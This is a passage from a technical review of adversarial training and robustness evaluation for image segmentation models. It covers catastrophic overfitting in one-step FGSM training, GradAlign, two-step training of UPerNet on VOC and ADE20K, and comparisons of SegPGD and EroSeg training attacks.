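3. **Give surviving models 100 steps, then 300.** Stop when extra steps change the score by much less than the difference that the test is meant to detect.
4. **Change the loss.** Run SEA and at least one attack on the network's internal features. For pixel accuracy, keep the worst result for each image, and for pooled mIoU, use the greedy search. Publish the score under each attack as well as the combined one.
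5. **Look for errors that the gradient misses.** Transfer perturbations from another adversarially trained model, and try a hard-label attack on a few images if there is enough computing power. Also raise the budget until the model fails. If it doesn't, the attack isn't working.
6. **Report the result as an upper limit.** Give the budget, step size, number of steps and image preparation, along with pixel accuracy, pooled mIoU and image-wise mIoU. On datasets with a lot of background, give the scores for object pixels separately.

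## Can segmentation models be made robust by training on one-step attacks?

Training on one-step attacks can make image classifiers robust to small perturbations, although they sometimes lose that robustness within a single epoch. For segmentation, the closest evidence comes from training on two-step attacks. One model trained this way had a pixel accuracy of 2.6% under attack, while another, which started from a more robust backbone, had 86.7%.

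### What each attack step costs

Adversarial training looks for network weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big].$$

Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so researchers approximate it with an attack. Each attack step requires one gradient computation, and the weight update requires another. Croce and colleagues therefore estimate that training with $k$ attack steps takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training.

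In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed adversarial training of a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10. An epoch took about 25 seconds with one attack step and 105 seconds with seven, close to the expected ratio of 2 to 8.

### How one-step training collapses in classifiers

Wong's group trained this classifier at a budget of 8/255 and tested it with 50 steps of PGD and ten random restarts.

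| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, one step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, one step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, one step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained with FGSM first gains some robustness to PGD and then suddenly loses all of it. Stopping training before the collapse preserved 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

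Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM and tracked its accuracy under attack. Around epoch 23 of 30, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have missed the collapse and seen a large improvement.

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the box. Within the same epoch, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the clean image became almost useless for predicting the gradient nearby. The network had learned to mask its gradient, as ImageNet classifiers trained on one-step attacks had done before.

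The same collapse occurred in a network with a single layer of four filters, where the cause was visible. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise. On clean images its output was mostly negative, so the ReLU units behind it were off, but slight noise switched nearly half of them on and changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters in deeper networks.

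### Why a random start helps, and where it stops helping

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because the network trains on perturbations from the whole box, not only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by pushing every ten-step PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so this variety doesn't explain why a random start helps.

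Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. If $a$ is the step size divided by ε, the root-mean-square change per input value is

$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{a^2}{2} - \tfrac{a^3}{6}}.$$

For a budget of 8/255, this gives about 6.5/255 for a step of 8/255 and 7.1/255 for a step of 10/255. A step of 16/255 always ends in a corner, so the perturbation is the full 8/255, as with FGSM. This matches the table, where the two shorter perturbations worked and both full-length ones failed.

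Training with FGSM at a step of 7/255 and no randomness gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, about the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Full-length FGSM gave only 36.35%, even though training stopped before the collapse in all three cases.

Shortening the step only postpones the problem. Training with a random start worked up to a budget of 9/255 and collapsed at 10/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. The next table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs without early stopping. Each model was tested at the same budget it was trained with.

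| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevents the collapse at both budgets, but it makes FGSM training about three times slower because its penalty requires differentiating a gradient. Training then takes roughly six times as much compute as ordinary training, the same as five-step PGD. At 8/255, two-step PGD needs half as much compute as GradAlign and does slightly better. At 16/255, two-step training also becomes unreliable, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs, and GradAlign does clearly better.

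Results from CIFAR-10 don't fully carry over even to other classifiers. On ImageNet, FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the version with a random start fell to 0.1% accuracy under PGD while plain FGSM kept 20.6%, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. These ImageNet results come from single runs, so the reversal may be partly due to chance.

### What newer work says about the cause

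Researchers still describe the cause in different ways. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found "abnormal" training images, on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these images appear before the collapse, so they could serve as an early warning. The paper also proposes penalizing them and reports that the penalty prevents the collapse with little extra computation.

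*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to the loss of features that several classes share. It compares the network before and after the collapse, so the loss of these features could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern in the training data that a network learns to treat as a trigger. This resembles label leaking, where a network infers the correct label from the perturbation.

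These accounts may describe parts of the same process. If a network's loss has become curved around each training image, one-step attacks would lower the loss, and the network would no longer need the features that had made it robust. Teymourian and colleagues group the main remedies into added noise, penalties and adaptive step sizes.

### The evidence on segmentation starts at two steps

Gu and colleagues write that one-step training doesn't work well for segmentation because one-step attacks fool too few pixels, but they didn't report testing this. The models in their tables were trained on attacks with three or seven steps, and elsewhere they say it is unclear how well fast training methods for classifiers carry over to segmentation.

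Their argument is also incomplete, because an attack that is weak against a finished model may still be strong enough during training. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed, for example, FGSM raised the loss almost as much as PGD until the collapse.

Segmentation may nevertheless be harder because of where training starts. The ResNet-18 in that run started from random weights, with a gradient alignment of 0.85. A segmentation model usually starts with a backbone already trained to classify clean ImageNet images, and such networks can have highly curved losses. The first gradient may then be a poor guide from the start of training.

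Croce and colleagues adversarially trained UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone on VOC at a budget of 4/255, varying the starting point, the number of attack steps and the length of training. The backbone came from either a standard ImageNet classifier or a robust one that had been adversarially trained. Under attack at 4/255, the robust classifier was 49.5% accurate and the standard one was 0.0% accurate.

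The table gives pixel accuracy under SEA, their combined test. The cost column gives the number of epochs times $k+1$, so its unit is one epoch of ordinary training. It excludes training the ImageNet backbone.

| Backbone at the start | Steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | 2 | 300 | 900 | 93.1% | 86.5% | 44.1% | 4.6% |
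| Standard | 5 | 50 | 300 | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% | 22.0% |
| Standard | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 92.8% | 88.6% | 71.5% | 23.7% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% | 9.3% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% | 28.1% |

With a standard backbone and 50 epochs, two-step training fails completely. Using five steps, training for six times as many epochs, or starting from a robust backbone each raises accuracy at 4/255 to almost the same level. At 8/255, which exceeds the training budget, the five-step model classifies 65.3% of pixels correctly, compared with 44.1% and 50.2% for the two-step models. Longer training and a robust backbone therefore only partly compensate for a weak training attack.

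Longer training also cancels the compute saved by using a weaker attack with fewer steps. Training with two steps for 300 epochs takes three times as much compute as training with five steps for 50 epochs, and the resulting model is less robust at 8/255 and 12/255. Starting from a robust backbone is a better use of compute if someone has already trained one, and several are publicly available.

It isn't clear whether the failed model ever became robust. Its clean accuracy of 93.4% equals that of a UPerNet trained without attacked images, which suggests that the two-step attack had little effect on its training. It may have learned to defeat that attack without becoming robust, as in catastrophic overfitting. But 300 epochs of the same training produced a robust model, so 50 epochs may have been too few.

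Measuring accuracy after every epoch, under both the two-step attack and a longer one, would distinguish between these explanations. Scores from the end of training are not enough. High accuracy under the two-step attack and almost none under the longer one would point to catastrophic overfitting.

Croce and colleagues contrast this failure with ImageNet classifiers, for which 50 epochs of two-step training are enough. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an ImageNet epoch contains about 150 times as many images (about 1.3 million, compared with 8,498 in their VOC training set).

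But the results on ADE20K show that too few images can't be the whole explanation. With about 20,000 training images, 128 epochs on ADE20K cover roughly as many images as 300 epochs on VOC. A UPerNet that started from a standard backbone and trained for 128 epochs on two-step attacks kept only 0.4% accuracy at 4/255 and 0.8% at 1/255, a quarter of the perturbation limit used in training. ADE20K is harder than VOC, with 151 classes compared with 21, and may need more training for that reason.

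A robust backbone helped less on ADE20K than on VOC. After 128 epochs of two-step training, accuracy was 45.9% at 4/255 and 5.9% at 8/255. Five-step training for only 32 epochs took half the computation and gave 56.2% and 30.6%. The two-step model had a slightly higher mIoU at 4/255 (15.1 compared with 13.7) but a lower one at 8/255 (1.9 compared with 5.0). When a robust backbone is available, cutting epochs can therefore save more computation than cutting attack steps, though it may lower accuracy on rare classes.

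Croce and colleagues didn't try one-step training. It would probably fail from a standard backbone wherever two-step training does. The outcome is harder to predict from a robust backbone, where one-step training would take two-thirds as much compute as two-step training. The loss might start out nearly linear, which suits FGSM, but the network could still learn to mask its gradient later. Running one-step training from a robust backbone, with and without GradAlign, would directly test the claim by Gu's group.

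### Does training on stronger attacks help?

Another way to save computation is to take few steps and make each one more effective. The SegPGD attack does this by giving less weight to pixels that the model already misclassifies. Gu's group trained PSPNet with half clean images and half SegPGD examples in each update. The table compares the mIoU of these models with that of models trained on ordinary PGD examples.

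| Dataset and training steps | PGD-trained, under PGD10 | SegPGD-trained, under PGD10 | PGD-trained, under PGD100 | SegPGD-trained, under PGD100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 3 | 20.04 | 26.6 | 13.89 | 14.49 |
| VOC, 7 | 21.79 | 25.73 | 16.97 | 19.23 |
| Cityscapes, 3 | 28.79 | 33.52 | 3.95 | 13.04 |
| Cityscapes, 7 | 26.00 | 27.13 | 22.8 | 23.13 |

Training on SegPGD examples helps in every row, but the gain varies a lot. With three training steps on VOC, the gain falls from 6.6 points under PGD10 to 0.6 under PGD100. On Cityscapes under PGD100, it is 9.1 points with three training steps and only 0.3 with seven. Going from three to seven ordinary PGD training steps helps more on both datasets, adding 3.1 points on VOC and 18.9 on Cityscapes.

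*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* repeated the comparison for PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on both datasets, with three and seven attack steps during training, and got a different result. Under PGD20, the SegPGD-trained model had a lower mIoU than the PGD-trained one in seven of the eight cases. The training setups evidently differ, since the paper's standard PSPNet has a clean mIoU of 59.23 on Cityscapes, compared with 73.98 for Gu's group. Whatever the reason, the benefit of SegPGD training isn't dependable.

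The same experiments included EroSeg, the paper's own attack, which starts with the correctly classified pixels that the model is least confident about. Models trained on EroSeg examples had the highest mIoU in all eight cases. Under PGD20, they beat PGD-trained models by 0.6 to 3.9 points, and by about 2.2 on average.

Part of that lead may reflect better segmentation in general. For DeepLabv3 on VOC with three training steps, EroSeg training raises the mIoU under PGD20 from 21.05 to 21.62 and the clean mIoU from 71.81 to 73.53. In both cases, the mIoU under attack is about 29% of the clean mIoU.

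The tests also stop at 20 PGD steps, which is too few to establish robustness. EroSeg training combines the losses on clean and attacked images. DDC-AT and SegPGD training do the same, and both methods failed when Halmosi and colleagues tested them with ten attacks. EroSeg-trained models need the same kind of test before anyone can call them robust.

### Why a better attack can be a worse teacher

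Croce and colleagues also tried adversarial training with their own attack losses and found no improvement over cross-entropy. They had expected this because the Jensen–Shannon loss gives almost no weight to badly misclassified pixels, which most need correcting.

This reasoning applies only if the new loss is also used to update the weights. A trainer could instead use the new loss only to find the perturbation, and update the weights with cross-entropy. Croce and colleagues don't say which version they tried and give no scores, so their result doesn't rule this out.

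But even that combination changes the examples the network learns from. The training formula uses the perturbation with the highest loss, while an attack on segmentation looks for the one that causes the most errors. In the earlier example with four pixels, an attack that counts errors should choose the perturbation that makes every pixel slightly wrong, even though the training loss, average cross-entropy, is higher for the one that makes a single pixel badly wrong. Either could be the more useful training example, since cross-entropy is a stand-in for the number of errors.

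An attack may also lose its advantage under the conditions used in training. Even with 300 steps, the choice of loss hardly mattered against the adversarially trained UPerNet at a perturbation limit of 4/255. When training uses that limit and only two to five steps, a better loss can do little to make the adversarial examples stronger.

A larger training perturbation can make the model less robust. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, a classifier trained with FGSM steps of 7/255 was 9 points more accurate under PGD than one trained with steps of 8/255. The shorter step uses less of the perturbation budget, but the loss is closer to linear over that distance, so the gradient better predicts which perturbations will raise the loss.
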